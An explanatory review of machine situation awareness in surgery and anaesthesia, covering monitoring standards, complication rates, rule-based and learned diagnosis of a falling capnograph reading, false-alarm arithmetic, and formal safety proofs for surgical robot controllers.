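# Machine situation awareness and unexpected events in operating rooms and other clinical settings

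## Situation awareness, unexpected events and the systems compared

A person has situation awareness when they perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Machine situation awareness means that a technical system performs the same three functions. It does not imply that the system is conscious. Many machines already in hospitals have a little situation awareness. A ventilator sounds an alarm when its tubing comes loose, and some surgical robots compute a cutting plan for an individual patient's bone and carry it out while the surgeon watches. Newer systems analyse video of the operation or use a language model to suggest what to do next.

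Most operations go roughly to plan, and a machine that only follows the plan handles those well enough. The hard cases are unexpected events, which depart from the planned course of care whether or not the system's designers foresaw them. Examples include a bleeding vessel, a reaction to a drug and a sensor slipping off a finger. Whether a machine can recognise such an event depends first on what is being measured in the room.

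### People, measurements and alarms in the operating room

A surgical team consists of surgeons, anaesthetists (anesthesiologists in American usage) and nurses. The surgeon operates. The anaesthetist gives the drugs, manages the patient's breathing and watches the vital signs. Nurses fetch equipment and blood, call for help and start the "timeout", a pause in which the team confirms that it has the right patient and procedure.

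Members of an operating team don't all see the same signs of an emergency. *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training* (Barker, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes two emergencies written for a virtual operating room, both set during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The first is a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which causes a sudden fall in oxygen that appears on the anaesthetist's monitor. The second is a bleed in the abdomen, which also worsens the vital signs, but the team needs the surgeon's camera to see how severe it is. A machine with access only to the camera would have almost no evidence of the pneumothorax, however good its vision.

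OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, updated in September 2025, lists the minimum monitoring that the American Society of Anesthesiologists requires. During general anaesthesia, the team must measure the oxygen in the inspired gas, the oxygen in the blood (by pulse oximeter, usually a clip that shines light through a finger), and the carbon dioxide and volume of the exhaled breath. They must also run an electrocardiogram (ECG) throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor temperature when they expect it to change significantly. The compulsory alarms include one for low oxygen in the inspired gas, one on the pulse oximeter and, for a patient on a ventilator, an audible one for a disconnected circuit. A qualified anaesthesia professional must stay in the room the whole time, except in emergencies or when there is a hazard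 such as radiation. A trained person is therefore normally there to hear the alarms, and designers of more advanced systems have mostly assumed that this person will be present.

Many hospitals fall short of the standard. *Practice of standard monitoring during anaesthesia in hospitals of North Kivu*, a survey from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, covered 40 health facilities. None of them recorded a carbon dioxide waveform, and 21 never used a pulse oximeter.

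### Endsley's three levels, for people and for machines

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, developed the three-part account of situation awareness in aviation. In anaesthesia, for example, perception is noticing that the patient's blood pressure has dropped. Comprehension is realising that the patient is bleeding. Projection is estimating what the blood pressure will be in ten minutes, which gives the team time to send for blood before they need it.

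*CAI4CAI*, a review of artificial intelligence in surgery and other interventions (Vercauteren, Unberath and colleagues, 2019), gives examples of machine counterparts to all three levels. Perception corresponds to detection, as when software marks a polyp in endoscope video. Comprehension corresponds to interpretation, as when a model infers the current step of the operation from the instruments and tissue in view. The step matters because blood that is ordinary during one step may be a bad sign in the next. Projection corresponds to forecasting, as when a model predicts how far an electrode will bend away from its planned straight path into the brain. The developers of that model compared plans that assumed rigid electrodes with the paths that scans showed after surgery. Vercauteren and colleagues expect such forecasts to make planning safer, as long as the model also gives a reliable estimate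 of its own uncertainty.

These abilities are narrow, and a system can have one without the others. For example, a polyp detector makes no forecasts, and a bending model has no information about what the surgeon is doing.

Incident reports give some idea of how much machine help at each level would be worth. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, examined incidents that German clinicians had reported anonymously. Two experts identified the critical action or omission in each report and judged that faulty awareness lay behind it in 163 of the 200. Perception had failed in 38.0% of all reports, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12.0%.

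The figures are weak evidence that better perception would prevent the most harm. Where one error led to another, the experts counted only the most basic one, which tilts the count toward perception. On their first reading, they agreed about the level of situation awareness involved in only 66.9% of cases. In some of the perception failures, nobody had taken a measurement, so software would have had nothing to interpret. In one report, a team moved a patient without a monitor because none was at hand, and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival.

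Critics also say that the concept can lead to circular reasoning, in which someone attributes a clinician's error to failed awareness and infers the failed awareness from the error. This criticism is weaker for machines, because an engineer can test detection, interpretation and forecasting separately, each against a known answer.

### Kinds of unexpected event

Some events are rare but well described. Malignant hyperthermia is the usual example. In people with an inherited susceptibility, certain anaesthetic gases and one common muscle relaxant trigger an uncontrolled rise in muscle metabolism. Carbon dioxide and temperature climb, and without treatment the patient may die. Most anaesthetists will seldom or never treat a case, but they have a protocol for it, which is to stop the trigger, give the drug dantrolene and cool the patient.

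Other events combine familiar elements in ways nobody planned for. Schulz and colleagues reprint a report from a lung operation in which the anaesthetist had pushed a suction catheter too far down the breathing tube. The surgeon then stapled across the airway, as the operation requires, and caught the catheter in the staples. The team had to open the chest to remove it. In another of their reports, an anaesthetist replaced an empty infusion bag. Concentrated adrenaline had filled two extension lines, and the fresh fluid flushed it into the patient, raising the systolic pressure to 250. A rulebook could describe every item involved and still have no rule for either accident.

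Finally, some events are entirely unforeseen because they contain an element that appears in no rule or training data. Examples are hard to give, since a designer who can describe an event has already foreseen it. Researchers therefore construct events that are new to the system under test.

An event's novelty therefore depends on how far it lies outside what a particular system's rules describe or its training data contain. Malignant hyperthermia can be much more novel for a trained model than for a rule-based system, because a few lines of written protocol cover it, while recordings of ordinary operations may not include a single case.

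A sensor fault can look like any of these events. In *It's not you, it's the design*, a study of what anaesthesiologists dislike about patient monitors, 16 participants (13%) named artefacts, which are false readings with a technical cause. Electrocautery, the electric current surgeons use to cut and seal tissue, disturbs the ECG, and patient movement disturbs the oxygen probe. One participant suggested that people stop attending to a sensor that often gives false readings, and so ignore it even when it is right. The usual remedy is to check a second signal. If the ECG looks chaotic but the oxygen probe still shows a regular pulse, the heart is probably beating normally. A machine that checks each number against its own limit cannot make this inference, which is part of comprehension.

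### How often the events happen

The fullest recent figures come from the Seventh National Audit Project (NAP7) of the Royal College of Anaesthetists in Britain. Anaesthetists filled in a form for every case on four days at each hospital site. Kane and Kursumovic's *NAP7 Activity Survey* reports a potentially serious complication in 1 in 18 cases. Excluding childbirth, where heavy bleeding is much more common, the survey covered 20,996 cases.

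| Event | Rate per 10,000 cases (95% interval) | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe low blood pressure | 116.7 (103.0–132.1) | 86 |
| Major haemorrhage | 52.4 (43.5–63.1) | 190 |
| Equipment failure | 10.5 (6.9–15.9) | 950 |
| Ventilator disconnection | 9.0 (5.8–14.1) | 1,100 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 4.3 (2.3–8.1) | 2,300 |
| Embolic event (a clot, gas or fat blocking a vessel) | 1.9 (0.7–4.9) | 5,200 |
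| Malignant hyperthermia | 0 (0–1.8) | no cases |

The zero for malignant hyperthermia is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 5,500.

These rates vary considerably with the setting and the definition. Urgent and immediate operations made up 16% of the caseload but 42% of the complications. Major haemorrhage occurred in 21.9 of 10,000 elective operations and in more than 100 of 10,000 emergencies. Barker and colleagues cite bleeding in about 10% of keyhole gallbladder removals, which is consistent with the British figure only if it includes much smaller bleeds. They cite rates of 0.01% to 0.4% for pneumothorax in the same operation.

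Even for cardiac arrest, estimates of frequency vary widely. Soar, Kane and Armstrong, in *NAP7 headlines and summary of key findings*, use a year's registry of 881 arrests to calculate an incidence of about 1 in 3,000 anaesthetics, and 1 in 8,000 for patients without significant other illness. The Association of Anaesthetists' *National analysis shows that 1 in 3000 patients experience cardiac arrest* compares that rate, 3 per 10,000, with estimates of 5.7 from the United States and 13 from Brazil. Yet the four-day survey in the same British audit gave a rate of 14.3 per 10,000 outside childbirth, nearly five times the registry's figure.

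Clinicians' diagnoses also contain errors, and a model trained on their labels will be trained on those errors too. An earlier British audit found anaphylaxis in 1 of 12,000 anaesthetics, far below the rate in the table. Soar and colleagues note that a panel reviewing cardiac arrests that anaesthetists had attributed to anaphylaxis often settled on another cause, so misdiagnosis may explain part of the gap.

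### Rules, learned models and mixtures

A rule-based system reaches conclusions by applying conditions and actions that people have written. The compulsory low-oxygen alarm is about the simplest such rule, with one measurement and one limit. A longer chain of rules might combine rising carbon dioxide, rising temperature and a recent dose of a trigger drug, and then display the malignant hyperthermia protocol. People can read and debate such rules before the system is used on patients. The weakness is that in situations the rules do not cover, the system does nothing or applies a rule that does not fit.

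Learned systems get their behaviour from data. Learned perception means using a trained model, such as the polyp detector, to recognise objects, actions or patient states. Learned reasoning means using a trained model, now usually a language model, to draw conclusions or make plans. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it can attempt perception and reasoning at once.

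Learned models are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between their training data and the data they receive in use. Vercauteren and colleagues call poor generalisation after even slight changes a recognised problem across medical imaging. They argue that more data from more hospitals would help, but past cases cannot include future endoscopes or uses that surgeons have yet to try. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is a partial solution. The clinician learns that the image is unusual, but someone still has to work out whether anything is wrong and, if so, what.

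Hybrid systems combine written rules with learned components, which let the rules respond to more kinds of events. In the case of the stapled catheter, a learned model could have recognised the stapler in the video, and a written rule could then have prompted the anaesthetist to confirm that the catheter was out of the way. This would probably have prevented the accident, but only if someone had thought of the combination of stapler and catheter beforehand and written the rule.

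### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

Robots also differ in how much they do by themselves, which is commonly rated on a scale from 0 to 5. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists the levels as no autonomy, robot assistance, task-level autonomy, supervised autonomy, high-level autonomy and full autonomy.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied Levels 1 to 5 of a similar scale to the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. A familiar example is the da Vinci system, whose instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. Four were at Level 2 and could carry out preprogrammed actions for one task, such as removing prostate tissue with a water jet along a map drawn beforehand.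 The other three were at Level 3, the highest level any of the robots reached, where the robot produces a strategy for the individual patient and the surgeon approves it. These three robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

Hardly any of this autonomy came from machine learning. Most of it was closed-loop control, in which a machine repeatedly measures its position or force, compares that with a target and corrects the difference. Machine learning appeared in the FDA filings of only two of the 49 robots, for tasks such as steering the camera, and manufacturers advertised it for three more.

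Levels should be compared with care across papers, because authors assign them differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at Level 4, since the machine removes the tissue and the surgeon only supervises, and they describe the pacemaker as effectively Level 5. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. An international technical report, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment*, provides a way to reconcile these ratings by identifying who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the result. The two groups hardly disagree about the bone-milling robot when it is described in these terms: software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the result.

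None of these scales measures situation awareness. A pacemaker acts for years with no clinician involved, using a few electrical signals from the heart. The milling robot does a good deal without anyone guiding it by hand, but the surgeon still has to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of uneventful cases in which it raises no alarm. A clinician who has just heard an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. This value depends heavily on how common the event is.

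Take an event that happens in 1 of 1,000 operations, close to the British rates for equipment failure and ventilator disconnection, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 100,000 operations there will be 100 events, of which the detector flags 95. There will also be 99,900 operations without the event, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, or 4,995. That makes 5,090 alarms with 95 true ones among them, about 1 in 54. In general, with *p* for the share of operations in which the event occurs,

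$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Better sensitivity barely changes the result, since even a detector that caught all 100 events would be right in only one of every 51 alarms. Specificity matters far more, and at 99.9% nearly half the alarms would be true. Overall accuracy is no guide here because a device that never sounded an alarm would be correct in 99.9% of operations.

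The calculation also treats a whole operation as one decision. If a detector instead gave a verdict every second, with 95% specificity for each verdict, it would produce about 180 false positives in an uneventful hour. A published specificity therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as one decision.

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which up to 90% of critical-care alarms were false. In a week-long count it describes, intensive-care staff classed 1,481 of 2,176 alarms as false and another 576 as the result of their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 119, about 5%, led to a change in treatment. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, accepting more false alarms. Frequent false alarms can cause alarm fatigue,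 in which staff grow used to the noise and respond late or not at all. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

An alarm that is right once in 54 times can still be worth having if it is easy to check. After an alarm, the event is about nineteen times as likely as it was before, and 53 unnecessary glances at the ventilator tubing are acceptable for catching one real event. So many false alarms would be unacceptable if the surgeon had to stop and open the abdomen each time. A robot that acted on such alarms without asking anyone would act wrongly nearly every time.

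Knowing the setting also helps. With the same 95% figures, a detector of major haemorrhage would be right in about 1 in 25 alarms in elective surgery and at least 1 in 6 in emergencies, because emergency patients bleed more often. This assumes the detector performs equally well in both settings. Emergency operations look different from elective ones, so if the developers trained it mainly on elective cases, distribution shift could remove some or all of the gain.

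## What logic and statistics can show about rules and learned models

During a general anaesthetic, a capnograph draws a little gas from the breathing circuit through a thin sampling line and measures its carbon dioxide. The reading at the end of each breath is normally within 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) of the level in the patient's arteries, according to *Implementation of Continuous Capnography Is Associated With a Decreased Utilization*. In keyhole surgery on the abdomen, the surgeon pumps carbon dioxide into the belly to make room for the instruments. Suppose halfway through such an operation the exhaled reading drops from 36 to 15 mmHg in under a minute.

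For carbon dioxide to reach the analyser, blood must carry it to the lungs, the ventilator must move it out and the sampling line must deliver it. A break at any point lowers the reading. In a gas embolism, gas from the abdomen enters an injured vein and obstructs the right side of the heart, so less blood reaches the lungs. A circulatory collapse from another cause has the same effect. A disconnected circuit lets the breath escape into the room. The sampling line can also clog, and Srinivasan (2011), in *Use of heat and moisture exchanger in intubated patients*, reports that condensed water and secretions frequently block it. Other readings usually help to separate the four causes:

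| Cause | Ventilator volume and pressure | Blood pressure and pulse | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas embolism | Roughly normal | Pressure falls | Stop the gas and deflate the abdomen |
| Circulatory collapse | Roughly normal | Pulse very weak or absent | Resuscitate and look for the cause |
| Disconnected circuit | Both collapse | Normal at first | Reconnect |
| Blocked sampling line | Normal | Normal | Clear or replace the line |

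### Four systems and the same fall

A threshold alarm compares a reading with a limit and does not diagnose the cause. What it detects depends largely on which readings are defined as abnormal. In *Sequence analysis of capnography waveform abnormalities during nurse-administered procedural sedation and analgesia*, the monitor displayed "No breaths detected" after ten seconds without a breath and had no other alert for the waveform. That setting would detect a disconnected circuit but miss an embolism that still left some carbon dioxide in each breath. *Capnogram plateau micro‑oscillations preceding end‑tidal CO2 decline as an early cue* (Matsumoto, Takeno and Sanuki, 2025) describes such a case during brain surgery, where air had entered a vein. End-tidal carbon dioxide fell from 37 to 30, small ripples appeared on the flat top of the waveform, and then the reading fell to 22. A low limit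 of 25 would have triggered an alarm only at the last step.

A small rule set can combine several measurements:

1. If carbon dioxide falls and the ventilator's volume and pressure fall too, report a disconnected circuit.
2. If carbon dioxide falls, the ventilator readings are normal and there is no pulse, report circulatory collapse.
3. If carbon dioxide falls, the ventilator readings are normal and blood pressure falls while the surgeon is using gas, report a possible gas embolism.
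4. If carbon dioxide falls and none of the other rules applies, report a blocked sampling line.

Anyone who knows anaesthesia can find faults in these rules before anyone uses them on a patient. Rule 3, for example, would also report an embolism when the patient was bleeding heavily.

To build a trained classifier, developers would collect recordings of past falls, label each with its cause and fit a model that assigns each cause a probability. The model could pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, such as Matsumoto's ripples. Similar models exist for more common events. *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation* applied machine learning to pauses in breathing. Examples of embolism are much harder to collect. *Gynaecological Laparoscopy Surgery Complicated Into CO2 Embolism, Cardiac Arrest and Severe ARDS* cites 15 cases in 113,253 keyhole gynaecological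 operations. At that rate, collecting 100 examples would take about 755,000 operations.

A language model needs the readings as text. Given those and a line about the operation, it would probably list all four causes, add others such as bleeding or a kinked tube, and suggest checks. It has an advantage here because it isn't limited to a fixed set of labels. But its training doesn't guarantee that the list is complete or in the right order, and rewording the same readings may change the answer. The tests with written emergencies can measure how often that happens.

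### A cause that none of them was prepared for

A breathing tube has an inflatable cuff that seals it against the windpipe. Anaesthetists inflate the cuff through a thin side tube that ends in a small balloon outside the mouth, and they measure the cuff's pressure there. *A rare case of endotracheal tube cuff leakage* (Nagasawa, Nishibata and colleagues, 2024) describes a spinal operation in which the volume of each breath suddenly fell from 450 ml to under 50 ml. The anaesthetists suspected a leaking cuff, but the gauge still read 28, the same as at the start.

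A fibre-optic light had burned through its holster, ignited the surgical drape and damaged the side tube. The heat made a hole on the cuff's side and melted the tube shut on the gauge's side, so the cuff lost its air while the gauge kept measuring the pressure in a small sealed pocket. The published case includes no carbon dioxide reading, but it would almost certainly have fallen because so little gas was moving through the breathing tube. Keyhole cameras also use fibre-optic light cables, so a similar accident is possible in the imagined operation.

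The threshold alarm would probably sound, because it depends only on the reading and not on the cause. The rule set would wrongly report a disconnected circuit under Rule 1, although this would at least send the anaesthetist to the right part of the equipment. Adding a rule for leaking cuffs might not help, because such a rule would naturally require a low cuff pressure. The classifier would probably also output disconnection, with high confidence, since the readings look the same. Its four probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot output "none of these". A language model might well suggest a leaking cuff and then withdraw the suggestion when given the normal gauge reading.

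The anaesthetists injected a little air despite the normal reading, and the pressure jumped, which indicated a fault in the inflation system. They inspected the tube, found the damage and replaced it. Any of the three diagnostic systems could in principle recommend injecting air as a test, but only if its rules, labels or training allowed for a misleading gauge reading.

### The closed-world assumption and the qualification problem

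Rule 4 diagnoses a blocked line by elimination. This uses the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats anything it cannot derive from its facts and rules as false. The assumption is sensible for complete records, such as a theatre list, where a patient whose name is missing is not having surgery that day. It is dangerous for causes of an emergency, because the system rules out any cause its rules don't cover. A system with an open-world assumption would leave the matter unknown. Some rule languages support both. Answer-set programming, which researchers have used to plan a surgical robot's movements, lets the programmer distinguish between a fact known to be false and one that merely has no support.

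Even the first condition in all four rules, a fall in exhaled carbon dioxide, is unsafe because an embolism does not always cause one. In *Massive Carbon Dioxide Embolism During Laparoscopic Liver Resection*, exhaled carbon dioxide rose from 30 to 50. In *Venous gas embolism*, a report of a gallbladder removal, it did not change. The clinicians in *A portent of catastrophic carbon dioxide embolism in laparoscopic hepatectomy* saw no fall at first, so they suspected bleeding, heart failure or a pneumothorax.

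*When Insufflation Goes Awry* (Kennedy and Zamper, 2023) gives the fullest account of how misleading the exhaled carbon dioxide reading can be. A patient having part of his liver removed lost oxygen saturation after the surgeon inflated his abdomen. The team treated him for narrowed airways, then for a severe allergic reaction, but he kept getting worse over the following hour. His exhaled carbon dioxide was an unremarkable 39, while a blood sample showed 71 in the arteries. The gap of 32, where 5 is normal, suggested that blood was bypassing the working parts of the lungs. An ultrasound probe in the gullet then showed gas in the heart. None of the four rules would have fired during that hour on the exhaled reading alone.

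Adding conditions can repair a rule, but no finite list of conditions is ever complete, which is known as the qualification problem. Published reports describe conditions that few rule-writers would have thought of. A rule such as "if the carbon dioxide reading falls and everything else is normal, the sampling line is blocked" holds only if nobody is suctioning the airway, because suctioning can also flatten the trace (*End-tidal capnographic monitoring to detect apnea episodes during flexible bronchoscopy under sedation*). Rules about high readings also need more conditions. Boyle, Gosling and colleagues (2023), in *An Unusual Cause of End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Rise During One-Lung Ventilation*, traced a high reading to surgical gas leaking through an open airway during a lung operation. Schüler, Goldbeck and Karchner (2018), writing for the manufacturer of an anaesthesia machine in *In response*,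 discuss two gallbladder operations in which a missing rubber seal raised the reading.

The problem is less damaging if the rules recommend actions instead of naming causes. Gas can stop reaching the analyser in indefinitely many ways, but there are only a few useful first actions: looking at the patient, checking for a pulse, ventilating by hand, and stopping the surgical gas. A rule that recommends all of these after any large unexplained fall in the reading can be useful without a complete list of causes. The drawback is more interruptions when the cause turns out to be water in the sampling line.

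### A proof about a surgical robot

In narrower problems, logic can cover every case the model allows. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) studied a robot that holds the tool together with the surgeon during surgery at the base of the skull. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a permitted region with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The tool moves freely in the middle of the region, meets growing resistance near a boundary and should stop at the boundary.

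The first version, which the designers had tested on a cadaver, slowed all movement near a boundary, including movement away from it. To remove that annoyance, they wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the motion perpendicular to the boundary:

$$v' = v - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)(v \cdot n)\,n$$

Here *v* is the tool's velocity, *d* its distance from the boundary, *D* the width of the slow zone and *n* a unit vector pointing from the boundary into the permitted region. The formula leaves the velocity unchanged at the outer edge of the slow zone and cancels all perpendicular motion at the boundary. If there are several boundaries, the controller applies the formula once for each.

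Kouskoulas and colleagues found that this design is unsafe when two boundaries meet at an acute angle. Suppose they meet at 60 degrees and the tool is in the corner. After the correction for the first boundary, the tool slides along it, approaching the second at 2 mm per second. The correction for the second boundary cancels this by adding 2 mm per second directly away from it. Because the boundaries partly face each other, half of that added velocity, 1 mm per second, carries the tool out through the first. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice.

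A second fault came from delay. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that a simple version of the controller would be safe for a single boundary if it could respond instantly. But the real software works in cycles of up to 18.2 milliseconds, so a tool moving faster than about 55 mm per second could cross a 1 mm slow zone between decisions.

Their replacement predicts the tool's path over the next cycle and, where necessary, multiplies the entire movement by a factor between 0 and 1. Shrinking a movement keeps the tool between its starting point and the place it would otherwise have reached. Slowing for one boundary therefore cannot push the tool through another. The proved statement has the form

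$$\text{safe} \rightarrow [\text{control}]\,\text{safe}$$

which means that if the tool starts inside every boundary, it remains inside them at every moment of every possible run. The proof covers any finite number of flat boundaries at any angle. It has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check them. Testing could never have covered so many combinations. A tutorial by Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, works through the much easier case of one boundary, where the fault at corners cannot arise.

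The proof is about a mathematical model, so it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. It assumes that the tool starts in a safe place and that no cycle lasts longer than the stated limit. The model treats the surgeon's force as changing at a steady rate within each cycle, and it replaces the robot's more complicated force response with a constant. The proof covers the algorithm but not the program code or the motors. Most importantly, it takes the boundaries as given, so if the surgeon draws one on the wrong side of an artery, the controller will keep the tool on that side.

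Proofs of this kind remain unusual. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* proves that a controller keeps a tool within a set distance and orientation of a beating heart, but notes that most surgical systems are too complex for existing methods. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) builds curved boundaries from CT or ultrasound models of the patient. These fit the body better than flat ones, but the 2013 proof does not cover them.

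### What test accuracy implies about the next patient

Nobody can write down in logic what a gas embolism looks like on a capnograph, so developers of learned models rely on statistics instead. They set aside some labelled cases, keep them out of training and count the errors. If the *n* test cases are independent and come from the same source as future cases, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{test accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

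With 1,000 test cases, the last term is about 3.9 percentage points. A classifier that scored 95% on them would therefore have a true accuracy of at least 91%, whatever kind of model it was and even if no one understood how it worked.

Like any overall accuracy, this average can hide complete failure on a rare event such as embolism. The formula is also valid only if developers did not keep adjusting the model until it did well on that test.

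The assumption about the source of the cases matters most. Two classifiers can agree on every test case and disagree completely about cases unlike any of them, and the test results are no basis for choosing between them. A small change of equipment can be enough to make new cases unlike the test cases. *Evaluation of accuracy, filter performance, and durability among capnography sampling lines*, a bench study, compared sampling lines sold as compatible with the same monitors and found that they differed in how much water it took to clog them and in accuracy, with errors of about 30 mmHg in some conditions. The study simulated patients breathing through masks and nasal tubes, so the errors may well be smaller with a breathing tube in place. Still, a hospital that changed its supplier could change a classifier's input even if its patients stayed the same.

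### What out-of-distribution detection and conformal prediction guarantee

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is, often by its distance from the training data. Developers then choose a cut-off, for example one that flags 1% of ordinary cases. The false-alarm rate stays near 1% as long as ordinary cases stay the same. The cut-off doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag novel events, because that depends on what those events look like, and nobody has data on them.

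The burned side tube, for example, was a novel event, but the low volume, low pressure and probable fall in carbon dioxide would look just like a disconnected circuit. A detector that used only those three signals could not flag the accident without also flagging ordinary disconnections. The opposite error is also possible. A new brand of sampling line could set off the detector in patient after patient although nothing is wrong with any of them.

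Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers. Suppose developers have 99 labelled cases not used for training, and want the set to contain the true cause 90% of the time. For each case, they compute an error score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true cause. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.80. For a new patient, they keep every cause with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives 0.55 to a blocked line, 0.30 to disconnection, 0.10 to embolism and 0.05 to collapse, the answer is "blocked line or disconnection".

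The guarantee is

$$P(\text{true cause is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

with α equal to 0.10 in this example. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the cut-off. The argument works even for a bad classifier, which will simply produce large and unhelpful sets.

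The 90% is again an average over all causes. If embolisms cause fewer than 10% of the falls, the method can leave embolism out of the set every time one occurs and still reach 90%. Developers can require 90% for each cause separately, but with fewer than nine labelled embolisms, the method can guarantee this only by including embolism in every set. For 99%, they need at least 99 labelled embolisms. At the gynaecological rate above, collecting nine would take about 68,000 operations, and collecting 99 would take about 750,000.

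The guarantee no longer holds if the data stop being exchangeable, which may happen after a move to another hospital or a change of equipment. Successive readings from one patient are also not exchangeable with readings from many different patients. Some versions of the method can adjust for a shift, but only if its form is known or correct labels arrive soon afterwards. In every version, if the true cause is missing from the list of labels, as it is for the burned tube, the set cannot contain the right answer.

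### Cummings's argument from human reasoning

The engineer Missy Cummings argues that these gaps reflect a basic limit of current artificial intelligence. She builds on Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill, rule and knowledge, to which she adds expertise. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, can be set out as follows:

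1. Tasks range from skill (keeping a car in its lane) through rules (stopping at a stop sign) and knowledge (recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves) to expertise (resolving several conflicting signs), and uncertainty increases along the way.
2. Skills rely mainly on bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data. Knowledge and expertise also need top-down reasoning, in which expectations and context fill in what the sensors miss.
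3. Machine learning approximates bottom-up reasoning, and written rules approximate rule-based behaviour. Neither of them, nor the two together, can supply top-down reasoning.
4. Safety-critical work sometimes involves high uncertainty.
5. Therefore, artificial intelligence should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

One of her examples is a driverless shuttle whose path was blocked by a reversing lorry. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse. In anaesthesia, keeping the patient's carbon dioxide steady would be a skill, following the protocol for a disconnection would be rule-based, and Kennedy and Zamper's inference from the gap of 32 would need knowledge. Testing a gauge that reads normal seems to be an example of expertise.

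The first two premises are a reasonable way to sort tasks. In *Informing Autonomous System Design*, Cummings (2018) presented the framework as an aid for dividing work between people and machines, which is a more modest use than proving what machines cannot do.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is much less secure than when Cummings wrote. She supported it with failures of computer vision, such as models that could not handle visual illusions or objects in odd positions. Language models now produce explanations and plans for situations that nobody wrote rules for, which at least resembles knowledge-based behaviour. Cummings could reply that they are completing patterns and will fail when no learned pattern applies. That may be true, but it is a prediction about performance that only tests on unfamiliar events can settle. She keeps to the same view in later talks. Slides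 from George Mason University (2024) include the statement "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty", and Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, groups the failures of self-driving cars under perception and planning.

A machine also may not have to reason as people do to respond well. A threshold alarm does no top-down reasoning, but it would still have drawn attention to the burned tube.

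The argument for human oversight also assumes that people will supply the missing reasoning in time. Kennedy and Zamper did supply it, but only after treating the wrong conditions for an hour. Cummings's examples include drivers who died because they were not paying attention while the car was steering. Her argument gives a good reason to doubt machines under high uncertainty, but it does not show that a human supervisor will do better. She also accepts that demanding perfection would mean giving up real benefits, and suggests that imperfect systems may be useful in protected settings, for example as slow shuttles on controlled routes.

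### A proved monitor around a learned component

Cummings is probably right that adding rules to a learned model does not give it judgment, but engineers can still use rules to limit what the model does. In the usual design, a learned component proposes an action and a much simpler monitor checks it against a written condition. If the action passes, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes a safe action, such as holding the tool still. A safety proof has to cover only the monitor, the substitute action and the machine's movements, so it holds however bad the proposals are.

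*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to a robot that cuts tumours from the lining of the gut. Its controller uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. If *h* is the distance to a protected tumour, the controller enforces

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

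where α here is a constant that sets how fast the tool may approach. With α equal to 2 per second, a tool 1 mm away may approach at no more than 2 mm per second, and at half that distance the limit halves. The method does not need a full model of the robot's mechanics, but it does need a lower-level controller that reliably produces the commanded velocity. The paper also claims that approaches based on virtual fixtures lack formal guarantees, which the proof by Kouskoulas and colleagues contradicts.

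The distance in the formula is a measurement. The monitor compares the tool's estimated position with the estimated position of the tumour, and if a CT scan from the previous day no longer matches the tissue, the robot can satisfy the condition perfectly while cutting in the wrong place. Engineers can add a margin. If the estimate is never wrong by more than *e* millimetres, keeping the tool at least *e* millimetres from the estimated boundary is enough. When a learned model supplies the estimate, "never" becomes a probability, and as long as the proof's other assumptions hold,

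$$P(\text{tool crosses the boundary}) \le P(\text{estimate is wrong by more than } e)$$

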